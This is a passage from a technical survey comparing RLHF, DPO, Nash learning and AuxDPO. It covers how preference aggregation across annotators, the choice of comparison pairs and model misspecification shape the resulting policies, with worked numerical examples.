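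DPO has no separate reward network, but it still assumes that one reward explains everyone's choices. It minimises the same loss, with implicit rewards in place of $r$, so with unlimited labels and a tabular policy its implicit rewards have the same gaps of 0.71 and 0.80. If the reference is uniform and $\beta=1$, both DPO and two-stage RLHF assign probabilities of 29% to A, 58% to B and 13% to C. At $\beta=0.1$, B gets 99.9%.

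B is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, while 49 annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring responses that many people find acceptable over responses with narrower but stronger support. Critics object that the Borda count can reward bland responses.

Which response has the higher average value depends on how strongly annotators prefer one to the other, and their rankings don't show this. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. Then the average value is 0.51 for A and 0.95 for B. If the 51 instead value B at 0.1 and the 49 value it at 0.2, everyone's ranking stays the same, but B's average falls to 0.15, below A's 0.51. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context determines every choice in this way, no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by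 average utility, even from unlimited comparisons.

A hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college illustrates the danger of pooling comparisons from users with different needs. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on the pooled comparisons therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the minority who need the money.

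Some developers unintentionally change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems replace the labels for each pair with the majority label before fitting. The fit then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, the Copeland rule. In the 51/49 example, this puts A first only because it treats a 51% majority as unanimous.

### How the choice of pairs changes the rewards

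If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, collecting more comparisons of one pair than another affects only how precisely a developer can estimate the rewards. If they do not, the imbalance can change the estimated rewards themselves, even with unlimited data.

If the developer in the 51/49 example never asks anyone to compare B with C, the model can fit the remaining comparisons exactly by setting A's reward 0.04 above the rewards of both B and C, so A ranks first. If the developer leaves out the comparison of A with B instead, B ranks first, and B's reward has no upper limit because B wins every comparison with C.

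The ranking can change even when every pair appears in the data. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution. A then ranks first only if C makes up less than 2% of the draws. No annotator puts C first, but its frequency determines whether the policy favours A or B.

A language model can make this worse because it often words the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that these near-duplicates can change the fitted rewards while adding almost no information about what people want. In the example, a model that wrote more paraphrases of C would push B up the ranking. A pairwise preference model largely avoids this problem because it learns a separate probability for each pair, but if nobody compares B with C, it too has to guess the result.

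### A game between policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a policy on the pairwise model without converting its predictions into rewards. They look for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The inner minimum finds the opponent that does best against $\pi$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player in this game can gain by switching to another policy. No opponent can beat it more than half the time.

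In the three-way cycle, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. In the 51/49 example, it always gives A, which beats every alternative 51% of the time, so 49 annotators get their last choice every time. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the equilibrium mixes several responses exactly when no single response wins a majority against all the others. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the 51/49 example shows that a preference game doesn't necessarily protect minorities better than a reward does.

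In practice, each player's objective includes a KL penalty for departing from the reference, with coefficient $\tau$. Each response's equilibrium probability is then proportional to its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(P(y\succ\pi^*)/\tau)$. With a uniform reference and $\tau=0.1$, the equilibrium in the 51/49 example gives A about 46%, B 50% and C 3%. The penalty keeps some probability on C, which helps B because B always beats C. With $\tau=0.01$, C's probability is close to zero, and A gets 73% and B 27%.

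Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is also less sensitive than reward maximisation to small changes in the population. In their example, each of three groups strongly prefers one response to another and is indifferent about the other pairs, and the strong preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. A policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives one response, and a small change in the group sizes can switch it entirely to another. This contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. With a uniform reference and $\beta=0.1$, two-stage RLHF would give the three responses probabilities of 45%, 23% and 32%.

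### Training against an opponent

The first step is to train a pairwise preference model, which must be able to treat the two responses jointly. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that if the model's output is simply the difference between two separate scores, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry reward modelling. Training by Munos and colleagues' method then repeats these steps:

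1. The current policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. An opponent policy writes another.
3. The preference model estimates the probability that people prefer the first response, and this probability serves as its reward.
4. A reinforcement learning update adjusts the current policy, with a KL penalty.

In Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the starting one. Many algorithms for solving games approach an equilibrium only in the average of all their past policies, which would require storing many language models. Munos and colleagues prove that, for tabular policies, the latest Nash-MD policy itself converges to the equilibrium of the KL-regularised game. A second version, Nash-EMA, uses a running average of past parameters as the opponent.

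*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) removes the separate opponent. Its method, self-play preference optimisation, samples several responses from one policy, compares every pair, and uses each response's share of wins as its reward. One policy is enough because the game is symmetric, so two players that start with the same policy and use the same update rule will always have the same policy. The guarantee applies to the average of the policies over training.

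Both methods use more computing resources than DPO because they need a preference model and new samples throughout training. Nash-MD has to generate an opponent's response for each response it trains on. Self-play reuses its own samples, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Training two separate policies against each other would require even more memory, and Swamy and colleagues warn that such training is often unstable.

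### How much average utility each method can lose

A policy that wins most comparisons can still leave people worse off on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how large this loss can be. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is that user's utility multiplied by a number $s$. The larger $s$ is, the more reliably people choose the response they prefer. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method finds, in the population where this ratio is largest.

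With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

however many users take part. Nash learning achieves this bound, with or without a KL limit. If people choose their worst response over their best 1% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, so Nash learning would always deliver at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

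Some loss is unavoidable because a comparison understates strong preferences. Suppose 2.3% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets nothing from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. With $s=4.6$, every comparison splits evenly, because a few near-certain votes for the special response offset many votes that are only slightly more likely to go against it. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but the labels don't distinguish it from them.

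RLHF has weaker guarantees, and DPO shares them because the two are equivalent in this analysis. Without a KL limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at most the square of Nash learning's, so at most about 5.5 at $s=4.6$. For large $s$, it is at least about twice Nash learning's. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with $s$. Gölz and colleagues show that it has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

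An example based on their proof shows how a KL limit can lead RLHF to select the worse of two responses. Suppose there are three responses and $s=4.6$. For 95% of users, X has a utility of 0.22, Y has 0 and Z has 1. For the other 5%, Y has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. X beats Y in 70% of comparisons and has about four times its average utility. But if 98% of the sampled responses are Z, almost every comparison involving X or Y is against Z. X beats Z 5.1% of the time and Y beats Z 5.9% of the time, so Y gets a slightly higher reward than X. This would do little harm if the policy could produce Z. But if the reference almost never produces Z and the KL limit keeps it rare, RLHF has to select between X and Y, and the rewards favor Y. Nash learning compares X and Y directly and selects X.

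This failure can occur only when the training pairs come from a very different distribution than the reference policy. Sampling pairs from the reference policy itself may be much safer, but Gölz and colleagues do not settle that case. Their results also describe the worst possible population rather than a typical one. For some populations, RLHF does better than Nash learning. In the earlier example, this happens if the 49 annotators strongly dislike A and the other 51 hardly mind getting B.

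Nash learning's guarantee applies to the population as a whole, so it can still serve particular groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the same bound to every group in a list, even when the groups overlap. Their policy gives different responses to different users, so it needs data on which groups each user belongs to. They tested it on human ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. Average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are far below the worst cases that the theory allows for RLHF, although choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all the responses a language model could write.

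### Evidence from language models

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful response in the other. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4%, and the combined model 25%. The combined model was almost as good as the helpfulness model at picking the more helpful response to ordinary prompts (68% against 73%), so a developer who checked only helpfulness might have missed its failures on jailbreaks.

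They also trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each response, where a wide range indicates that annotators might disagree. When they judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range, one version of the model scored the harmful answer higher only 13% of the time, with 66% accuracy on helpfulness. This is direct evidence that pooled labels can distort a language-model reward. The researchers did not train a chatbot on any of these rewards, so the effect on a policy is less certain.

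The evidence for preference games is less direct. Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on simulated control tasks, where their method learned from fewer samples than reward models did and also handled cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise text and used another language model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare them with each other and with an RLHF baseline. This comparison measures head-to-head wins, which the game optimises, but it cannot show that readers would be better off on average.

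### The case for a single reward

A single number per response can still be enough, since average utility is itself a scalar. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that average utility is all a developer needs to find the policy with the highest average utility after a KL penalty. On this view, the problem is how Bradley-Terry fitting estimates the scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the usual fit ranks responses correctly by average utility when individual deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Ordinary random disagreement may therefore do little harm. The risk comes from responses that divide people much more than others do, such as information about Pell Grants.

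Scalar rewards are also simple. Liu and colleagues point out in their statistical survey that if the reward is a weighted sum of a network's features, fitting a Bradley-Terry model is just logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. Developers can use the resulting score to rank any number of responses, and the ranking can never place A above B, B above C, and C above A. Some developers may want that consistency even if their annotators' preferences lack it.

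When a Bradley-Terry reward explains the preferences and the policy can choose any response, Nash learning and reward maximisation select the same response. If the policy is restricted, the two methods can select different policies, as Munos and colleagues note. Suppose one permitted policy always earns a reward of 1, and the other earns 10 on 30% of prompts and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average reward, 3 against 1, but wins only 49% of comparisons with the first. A developer who cares about rare, very good answers would prefer the reward objective here.

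How well a single reward scale fits depends on which preferences the data combine. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' models, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, and hidden context accounted for the other 11%. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, the responses accounted for 53%. A second model gave 63% and 41%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but in both models a single scale fit much better when annotators had followed the same instruction. A developer who knows which instruction each annotator followed can train a separate reward model for each instruction, though someone still has to decide how much weight each model gets.

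## When the models cannot represent the best reward or policy

Two-stage RLHF and DPO can miss the best policy because a network cannot represent it, even when every label comes from a single reward scale. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, labels are unlimited, and every training stage reaches its optimum. The only remaining limit is the *model class*, the set of functions that a network can represent with some setting of its parameters. The target is *realizable* if the class contains it. Otherwise the model is *misspecified*, and no amount of data or training will fix that.

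Shi and colleagues compare the two methods when the reward model, the policy, or both are misspecified. They call a reward model strong if it can represent the true reward and a policy strong if it can represent the KL-regularised optimum. They score the final policy by the KL-regularised objective with the true reward, and assume that both responses in each training pair come from the reference policy.

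| Reward model | Policy | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Equal | Both methods reach the true optimum |
| Strong | Weak | RLHF is at least as good, and online DPO may not close the gap | RLHF learns the true reward, then finds the best policy in the class. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best fits the labels |
| Weak | Strong | DPO is at least as good | RLHF optimises an inaccurate reward. DPO can fit the optimal policy directly |
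| Weak | Weak | Equal if the classes match, otherwise either can win | Matching classes give the same fitted reward. Otherwise the result depends on which fitted reward is better |

With a strong reward model and a weak policy, RLHF's advantage follows almost directly from the scoring rule. Shi and colleagues score policies by the same objective that RLHF maximises in its second stage, and RLHF searches a set of policies that includes DPO's, so it cannot do worse than DPO. Showing that DPO can do strictly worse is harder, but an example with a single-parameter policy is enough.

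### A policy with one parameter

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to

$$\big[\,e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\,\big].$$

The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so each response starts with a probability of one third. Raising $\theta$ moves probability towards A and lowering it moves probability towards B. The odds of A against C always equal the odds of C against B, so the policy can never favour both A and B over C.

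Let A and B each have a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, with $\beta = 0.1$. An unrestricted policy would split almost all its probability between A and B and score 0.96. The one-parameter policy can't do that, but it can nearly eliminate C by giving almost all its probability to either A or B alone. RLHF with an accurate reward does this by setting $\theta$ to about 10 or −10, and scores 0.89.

DPO leaves $\theta$ at zero and scores 0.67, the same as the reference. A beats C in 73% of comparisons, which pulls $\theta$ up. B also beats C in 73% of comparisons, which pulls $\theta$ down by the same amount. A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other, which the policy reproduces only at $\theta = 0$. DPO chooses the $\theta$ that best predicts all three percentages, which is a different goal from avoiding C.

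The size of the gap depends on $\beta$. In this example, once $\beta$ exceeds about one third, the KL penalty outweighs any gain from avoiding C. RLHF then stays at the reference too, so the two methods agree even though the policy is still misspecified.

Collecting new comparisons during training does not always help. Shi and colleagues prove this with an example in which A and B each have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, $\beta = 1$ and $\theta$ is limited to between −2 and 2. RLHF moves $\theta$ to one end of the range and scores 9.93. DPO keeps $\theta$ at zero and scores 8, and so does online DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective closer to RLHF's. If the policy moves towards A, comparisons between A and B still come out even, and B still beats C. Together, these results push $\theta$ back towards zero more strongly than A's wins over C push it away.

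A restricted reward model can make RLHF do worse than DPO. In the same example, A, B and C have rewards of 1, 1 and 0. If the reward model must place C's reward halfway between A's and B's, its best fit gives all three responses the same reward. Moving the policy away from the reference then cannot raise the reward in RLHF's second stage, even if the policy can represent any distribution. With $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF therefore scores 0.67, while DPO, which does not use this reward model, reaches the unrestricted optimum of 0.96.

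### When both networks are weak

If neither network can represent its target, the comparison between RLHF and DPO depends on which rewards each network can express. Each policy in a policy class defines an implicit reward. If the explicit reward model can express exactly the same set of rewards, up to a constant for each prompt, RLHF and DPO end with the same policy, as in Swamy and colleagues' theorems. That policy may still be far from the best one available.

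Shi and colleagues show that either RLHF or DPO can do better when the two sets differ, even if one set contains the other. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are again 1, 1 and 0 for the one-parameter policy, and the reward model can express only one reward function, which ranks A above C and C above B. This function wrongly ranks B last, although B is as good as A. The error happens to help RLHF, because optimising this reward raises $\theta$ to 1, which takes some probability away from C. RLHF therefore scores 0.73, while DPO scores 0.67.

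A more flexible reward model can also make RLHF worse. In another of Shi and colleagues' constructions, the policy's $\theta$ must be at least 10, and the reward model can express everything the policy's implicit reward can, plus one extra function with rewards of 2, 2 and 0. The extra function fits the labels better than the alternatives, but it doubles the true gap between C and the other responses. RLHF therefore pushes $\theta$ to about 20, while DPO stops at 10 and scores better by only about 0.000005. This proves that RLHF can do worse than DPO, but it gives no reason to expect a noticeable loss in practice.

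In all these cases, comparing DPO with RLHF means comparing two learned rewards, because DPO's final policy is optimal for its implicit reward and RLHF's is the best policy in the class for its explicit reward. A developer usually doesn't know the true reward, so they can't use the table to predict which method will be better when the reward network can't represent the best reward and the policy network can't represent the best policy.

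### Why online DPO can win when the classes match

Online DPO can beat both offline DPO and two-stage RLHF when the reward and policy classes match and both are misspecified. For example, suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 24, 12 and 0, with $\beta = 1$ and $\theta$ again between −2 and 2. The reward model has the same limitation as the policy, so it must assign C a reward halfway between those it assigns A and B.

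The best policy in this class favours A as much as the class allows. But B almost always beats C, and the class can reproduce that only with a negative $\theta$, which would favour B over A. Under the uniform reference, comparisons of B with C make up a third of all comparisons between different responses. The fitted $\theta$ is therefore a compromise, at about 0.76. RLHF and offline DPO both reach this value and score 15.6.

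In online DPO, the pairs come from the current policy. As $\theta$ rises, the policy produces B less often, so comparisons of B with C become rare and have less influence on the fit. This lets $\theta$ rise further, until it reaches the limit of 2, where the policy scores 20.3. By then, only 1.6% of comparisons between different responses pair B with C, while 87% pair A with C. The class still can't represent the true reward, but its remaining errors are on responses the policy rarely gives.

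Shi and colleagues explain the general principle by identifying what a reward model should minimise to produce a good policy. When the policy can represent the optimum for any reward the model might learn, this is the squared error in reward gaps between responses that the resulting policy would write. Maximum likelihood on a fixed dataset instead fits the pairs in that dataset. A realizable reward model can fit both sets of pairs perfectly, so the distinction disappears. But when the model is misspecified, improving accuracy on some pairs reduces it on others, so the choice of pairs matters.

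The advantage in this example comes from the new labels, which follow the true preferences. Two-stage RLHF could gain the same advantage if developers collected labels on the policy's own responses and refitted the reward model. Online DPO would go back to 0.76 if it took its labels from a reward model fitted to the offline pairs, because the new pairs would only repeat that model's errors. Developers often use such a reward model to save money.

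### DPO as a projection

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes geometrically what DPO does when the policy class cannot represent the best policy. A reward function assigns one number to each response in a fixed set, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per response. The implicit rewards that a policy class can express form a surface in this space. For the one-parameter policy, the surface is a line, since the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$ for A, $-\beta\theta$ for B and zero for C, ignoring a constant added to all three.

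If the true reward $r^*$ lies on the surface, DPO finds it. If it lies off the surface, DPO picks the point on the surface whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones:

$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r}\; \sum_{y,\,y'} n_{y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{r^*}(y\succ y')\,\Big\|\,P_{r}(y\succ y')\Big).$$

Here $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times judges compared $y$ with $y'$, and the KL divergence measures how far the predicted split for that pair is from the true one. The formula follows from the DPO loss because, with unlimited labels, the average loss on a pair is this divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy.

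The counts $n_{y,y'}$ don't matter when the true reward lies on the surface, because every divergence can then be zero at once. When the true reward lies off the surface, the counts determine which errors DPO accepts. The same sensitivity to the choice of pairs arises when preferences don't fit one reward scale, but here they fit one perfectly and the policy model can't represent the true reward.

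### How DPO can make a policy worse than its reference

In Shi and colleagues' symmetric example, DPO fails to improve on the reference, and Gopalan and colleagues show that it can also make the policy worse. They use the one-parameter policy with rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Apart from a constant, these match the rewards in the earlier worked example, where an unrestricted policy gave B a probability of 0.665.

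The reference policy has an expected reward of 1. Training ought to favour B by lowering $\theta$, because the expected reward is about 1.20 at $\theta = -0.5$ and about 0.88 at $\theta = 0.5$.

But suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A wins 73% of them, and the policy can match this only by raising $\theta$. With $\beta = 1$ and no other comparisons, DPO would set $\theta$ to exactly 1. This fits the data but also makes B the least likely response, because the policy can't raise A against C without lowering B. The mistake can't be detected from the data, which include no comparisons with B.

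A few comparisons with B are not enough to prevent it. The table gives results for $\beta = 1$. The imbalanced data contain 50 comparisons of A with C and five of each other pair, and the balanced data contain ten comparisons of each pair.

| Method | $\theta$ | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, imbalanced data | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
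| DPO, balanced data | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

With the imbalanced data, DPO lowers the probability of the best response, raises that of the second best, and ends with a lower expected reward than it started with. If judges compare A with B as often as they compare B with C, the sign of $\theta$ flips when comparisons of A with C exceed about 65% of the total. The calculation uses exact preference probabilities and the exact minimum of the loss, so neither scarce labels nor poor optimisation causes these results.

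This imbalance wouldn't arise if developers drew both responses from the uniform reference many times, because all three pairs would then be equally common. DPO does fairly well in that setting. But a real dataset often has just one pair per prompt, out of an enormous number of possible pairs, so almost every count is zero. Whether this causes similar harm depends on how the network generalises between prompts, which the example leaves out.

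RLHF avoids the problem if its reward model is accurate. The reference policy is available to RLHF and has an expected reward of 1 with no KL penalty, so any policy that scores at least as well on the RLHF objective must also have an expected reward of at least 1. A reward model that can represent any three rewards recovers the correct ones from either dataset.

### How the two analyses fit together

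Gopalan and colleagues assume that the reward model has learned the true reward accurately, so their guarantee applies when the reward model is strong and the policy is weak, and doesn't show that RLHF is better in general. Shi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the case of a strong reward model and a weak policy.

Without the assumption, RLHF can make the same mistake. Suppose the reward model for the imbalanced data has the same limitation as the policy and must place C halfway between A and B. Maximum likelihood then gives rewards of 0.40 for A, −0.40 for B and 0 for C. With $\beta = 1$, RLHF's second stage sets $\theta$ to 0.40, just as DPO does. The expected reward falls to 0.90 under both methods, as Shi and colleagues' result for matching classes implies.

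The two papers also examine different ranges of $\beta$. Gopalan and colleagues study large values, which keep the trained policy close to the reference and let them approximate the surface of implicit rewards with a flat one. In Shi and colleagues' symmetric example, a gap appears only when $\beta$ is small.

When $\beta$ is large, Gopalan and colleagues find a simple expression for where RLHF goes. With one parameter it is

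$$\theta_{\text{RLHF}} \approx \theta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r^*,\, f)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(f)},$$

where $f(y)$ is the rate at which the log-probability of response $y$ changes as $\theta$ increases. For the example, $f$ is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. The covariance is −1/3 and the variance is 2/3, so $\theta$ moves to $-0.5/\beta$. Both averages are over responses from the reference policy, and the comparison counts don't appear anywhere. RLHF weights its errors by how often the policy writes each response, whereas DPO weights them by how often judges compared each pair.

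### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues use this result to design AuxDPO, a corrected version of DPO that adds an adjustable number $\delta(y)$ to the implicit reward of each response. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent, so that part no longer distorts the fit. After training, the developer discards the numbers and keeps the policy.

Without a restriction, the auxiliary numbers could explain all the labels by themselves and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore requires

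$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = 0.$$

This condition limits $\delta$ to changes in the reward that wouldn't affect where RLHF moves the policy when $\beta$ is large. In the example, the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 split into two parts. One part is −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express. The other is 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which satisfies the condition and goes into $\delta$. With $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO therefore sets $\theta$ to −0.5 whether or not the comparisons are balanced, and the expected reward rises to 1.20.

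That is much better than DPO with imbalanced data, but RLHF's exact optimum for $\beta = 1$ is $\theta = -1.00$, with an expected reward of 1.42. The approximation behind AuxDPO takes the policy only halfway to that optimum. At $\beta = 10$ the approximation is much closer, giving $\theta = -0.050$ compared with the exact $-0.053$. In Shi and colleagues' symmetric example, AuxDPO doesn't help. The rewards of 1, 1 and 0 already satisfy the condition on $\delta$, so the auxiliary numbers absorb the whole reward and the policy stays at the reference for any value of $\beta$.

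For language models, AuxDPO stores two auxiliary numbers per preference pair and replaces the exact condition with a penalty, computed one batch at a time for large models. The theory considers every possible response, of which there are far more than the policy has parameters, so many choices of $\delta$ satisfy the condition. A training set, however, usually has far fewer responses than a network has parameters. Unless the responses' gradients are linearly dependent, the condition then holds exactly only when every auxiliary number is zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. The implementation includes a term that keeps the numbers away from zero, so any gains might come partly from an effect that the theory doesn't describe, such as less pressure to fit individual labels.

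Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. The model answered 25.4% of questions correctly before preference training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained it on part of the exam and tested it on the rest, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

They also measured how often three models gave the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO improved this accuracy by 32% relative to the starting model, compared with 14% for DPO. For Qwen3 0.6B, AuxDPO raised it by 18% and DPO reduced it by 8%. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, though in one of them another variant of DPO did better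 than both.

Ranking a given pair correctly is a weak test of how a policy behaves, because it doesn't show what the model writes when it answers freely, and because even the optimum of the KL-regularised objective can give the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. The exam results use the model's own answers, but an exam question has a correct option and requires little of the judgement that preference training is usually for. Gopalan and colleagues also didn't run two-stage RLHF on the language models. The experiments therefore support AuxDPO as an improvement on DPO for these tasks, but don't show whether it brings the policy closer to RLHF's.

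If misspecification causes DPO's losses, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters are trainable. Gopalan and colleagues varied the trainable share of the network from 25% to 100%, and also tried training only the last block or a small set of weights added to it. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in these most restricted settings, which fits the explanation. But it also did better when every parameter was trainable. AuxDPO also used more memory for the 8-billion-parameter model, reserving about 81 GiB on most of the eight processors, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

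### Which network is more likely to fall short

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size, because a policy generates a response one token at a time. A reward model only has to score the finished response, whereas the best policy's probabilities for the first token depend on every continuation that could follow.

They express this with a value $q^*$ for each token. At the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the whole response. At any earlier token $y_t$, it is

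$$q^*(y_t) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(s)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $s$ is the next token and both values also depend on the prompt and the text so far. The best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each token by $\exp(q^*/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose a correct solution to a maths problem has reward 1 and an incorrect one has reward 0, with $\beta = 0.1$. The reference finishes correctly half the time after one opening and 1% of the time after another. The values of the two openings are 0.93 and 0.54, so the best policy multiplies the odds of the better opening against the worse one by about 50 compared with the reference. To represent this, a policy must encode how often the reference would succeed after each opening, while a reward model only has to recognise a correct solution.

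Two-stage RLHF and DPO have the same difficult target policy, but they differ when the model cannot represent it. RLHF with an accurate reward still finds the best policy the model can represent. DPO fits the policy itself to the labels, so the policy's limitations also distort what it learns from them. Shi and colleagues add that the more complex target can increase the number of labels DPO needs.

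This may explain why developers can often get good results with a reward model much smaller than the policy, as Ouyang and colleagues did. The argument is weaker for tasks where judging a finished response is itself hard. A small reward model may be able to score the politeness of an answer accurately but not the soundness of a long legal argument, and the reward model could then be what limits the results.

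### Tests on a small language model

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful responses. They treated an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward, so they could score every policy exactly as in their theory. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

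To make the policy weak, they froze the first half of its blocks, the layers that process text in sequence, and trained only the rest. For a strong reward model, they gave RLHF the true reward. For a weak one, they trained only the last block and the output layer of a copy of GPT-2-large on the dataset's safety labels. They compared RLHF with online DPO, which learned from the true preference probabilities for its own samples.

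The results matched the predictions for misspecified models. RLHF did better with the true reward and a restricted policy. Online DPO did better with a weak reward model, whether the policy was restricted or fully trainable. With the true reward and a fully trainable policy, the two methods should have the same optimum, but RLHF gained a clear advantage when the reward scale increased from 0.4 to 4. This also fits the theory, in which online DPO's training loss departs further from the RLHF objective as the reward scale grows.

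For the policy stage of RLHF, the experiments used a simpler loss instead of PPO. This loss trains the policy until the gaps between its implicit rewards match the gaps between the rewards it is given. The comparison is cleaner as a result, because RLHF and online DPO then both learn from pairs that the policy has written and differ mainly in the loss and the source of the feedback. However, the experiments don't test PPO, and because they used online DPO throughout, they don't test the original offline version of DPO on these cases either.

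The weak-reward experiments favour online DPO by design, because it learned from the true preferences while RLHF had only an imperfect model of them. A developer with a reliable judge for every new response could use that judge for RLHF too. Besides having frozen layers, the weak reward model learned from a finite set of labels, which might not have agreed with the harmlessness model used as the true reward. Some of RLHF's shortfall may therefore come from the data rather than the frozen layers.

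Experiments on a small model can test whether restricting one network shifts the advantage in the predicted direction, but they can't measure how large the effect is for a current chatbot, whose policy may have hundreds of times as many parameters. Freezing half of GPT-2-large surely limits it, but nobody knows whether even the fully trainable version could represent the optimum, so "strong" and "weak" are relative terms in these experiments.

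Shi and colleagues cite larger studies whose results point the same way. For example, they suggest that DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments because the reward model was weak, since it started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three passes over the data. That is plausible, but the theory allows either method to win when both networks are imperfect, so it can explain almost any result after the fact. A stronger test would be to change the size of one network at a time, keep the labels and the optimiser fixed, and predict in advance which method will gain.

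## How much data each formulation needs and how well it generalises

A network that can represent the best policy must still learn it from a limited number of comparisons. With limited data, RLHF and DPO can learn different policies even if they would learn the same one from unlimited labels, because the function DPO fits can be more complicated than the reward behind the labels. They can also differ on responses unlike any in the training data, where RLHF's explicit reward and DPO's implicit reward tend to be wrong in different ways.

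### What a policy has to learn

A policy has to learn the token values $q^*$ that Shi and colleagues describe. These equal the reward at the last token and, before that, combine it with the reference policy's likely continuations. At each step, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)} = q^*(y_t) - q^*(y_{t-1}).$$

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far, and $\beta\log Z$ replaces $q^*(y_{t-1})$ at the first token. Summing these differences over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves $r(y) - \beta\log Z$, the implicit reward of the whole response.

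Suppose every response has two tokens, an opening (A or B) and an ending (right or wrong). The reward is 1 for a right ending and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the opening, and $\beta = 1$. The reference picks each opening half the time, then picks the right ending 90% of the time after A and 10% after B. The table gives the log-ratio of the best policy to the reference for each token.

| Response | Reward | Opening | Ending | Total |
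|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| A, wrong | 0 | 0.31 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| B, right | 1 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| B, wrong | 0 | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.62 |

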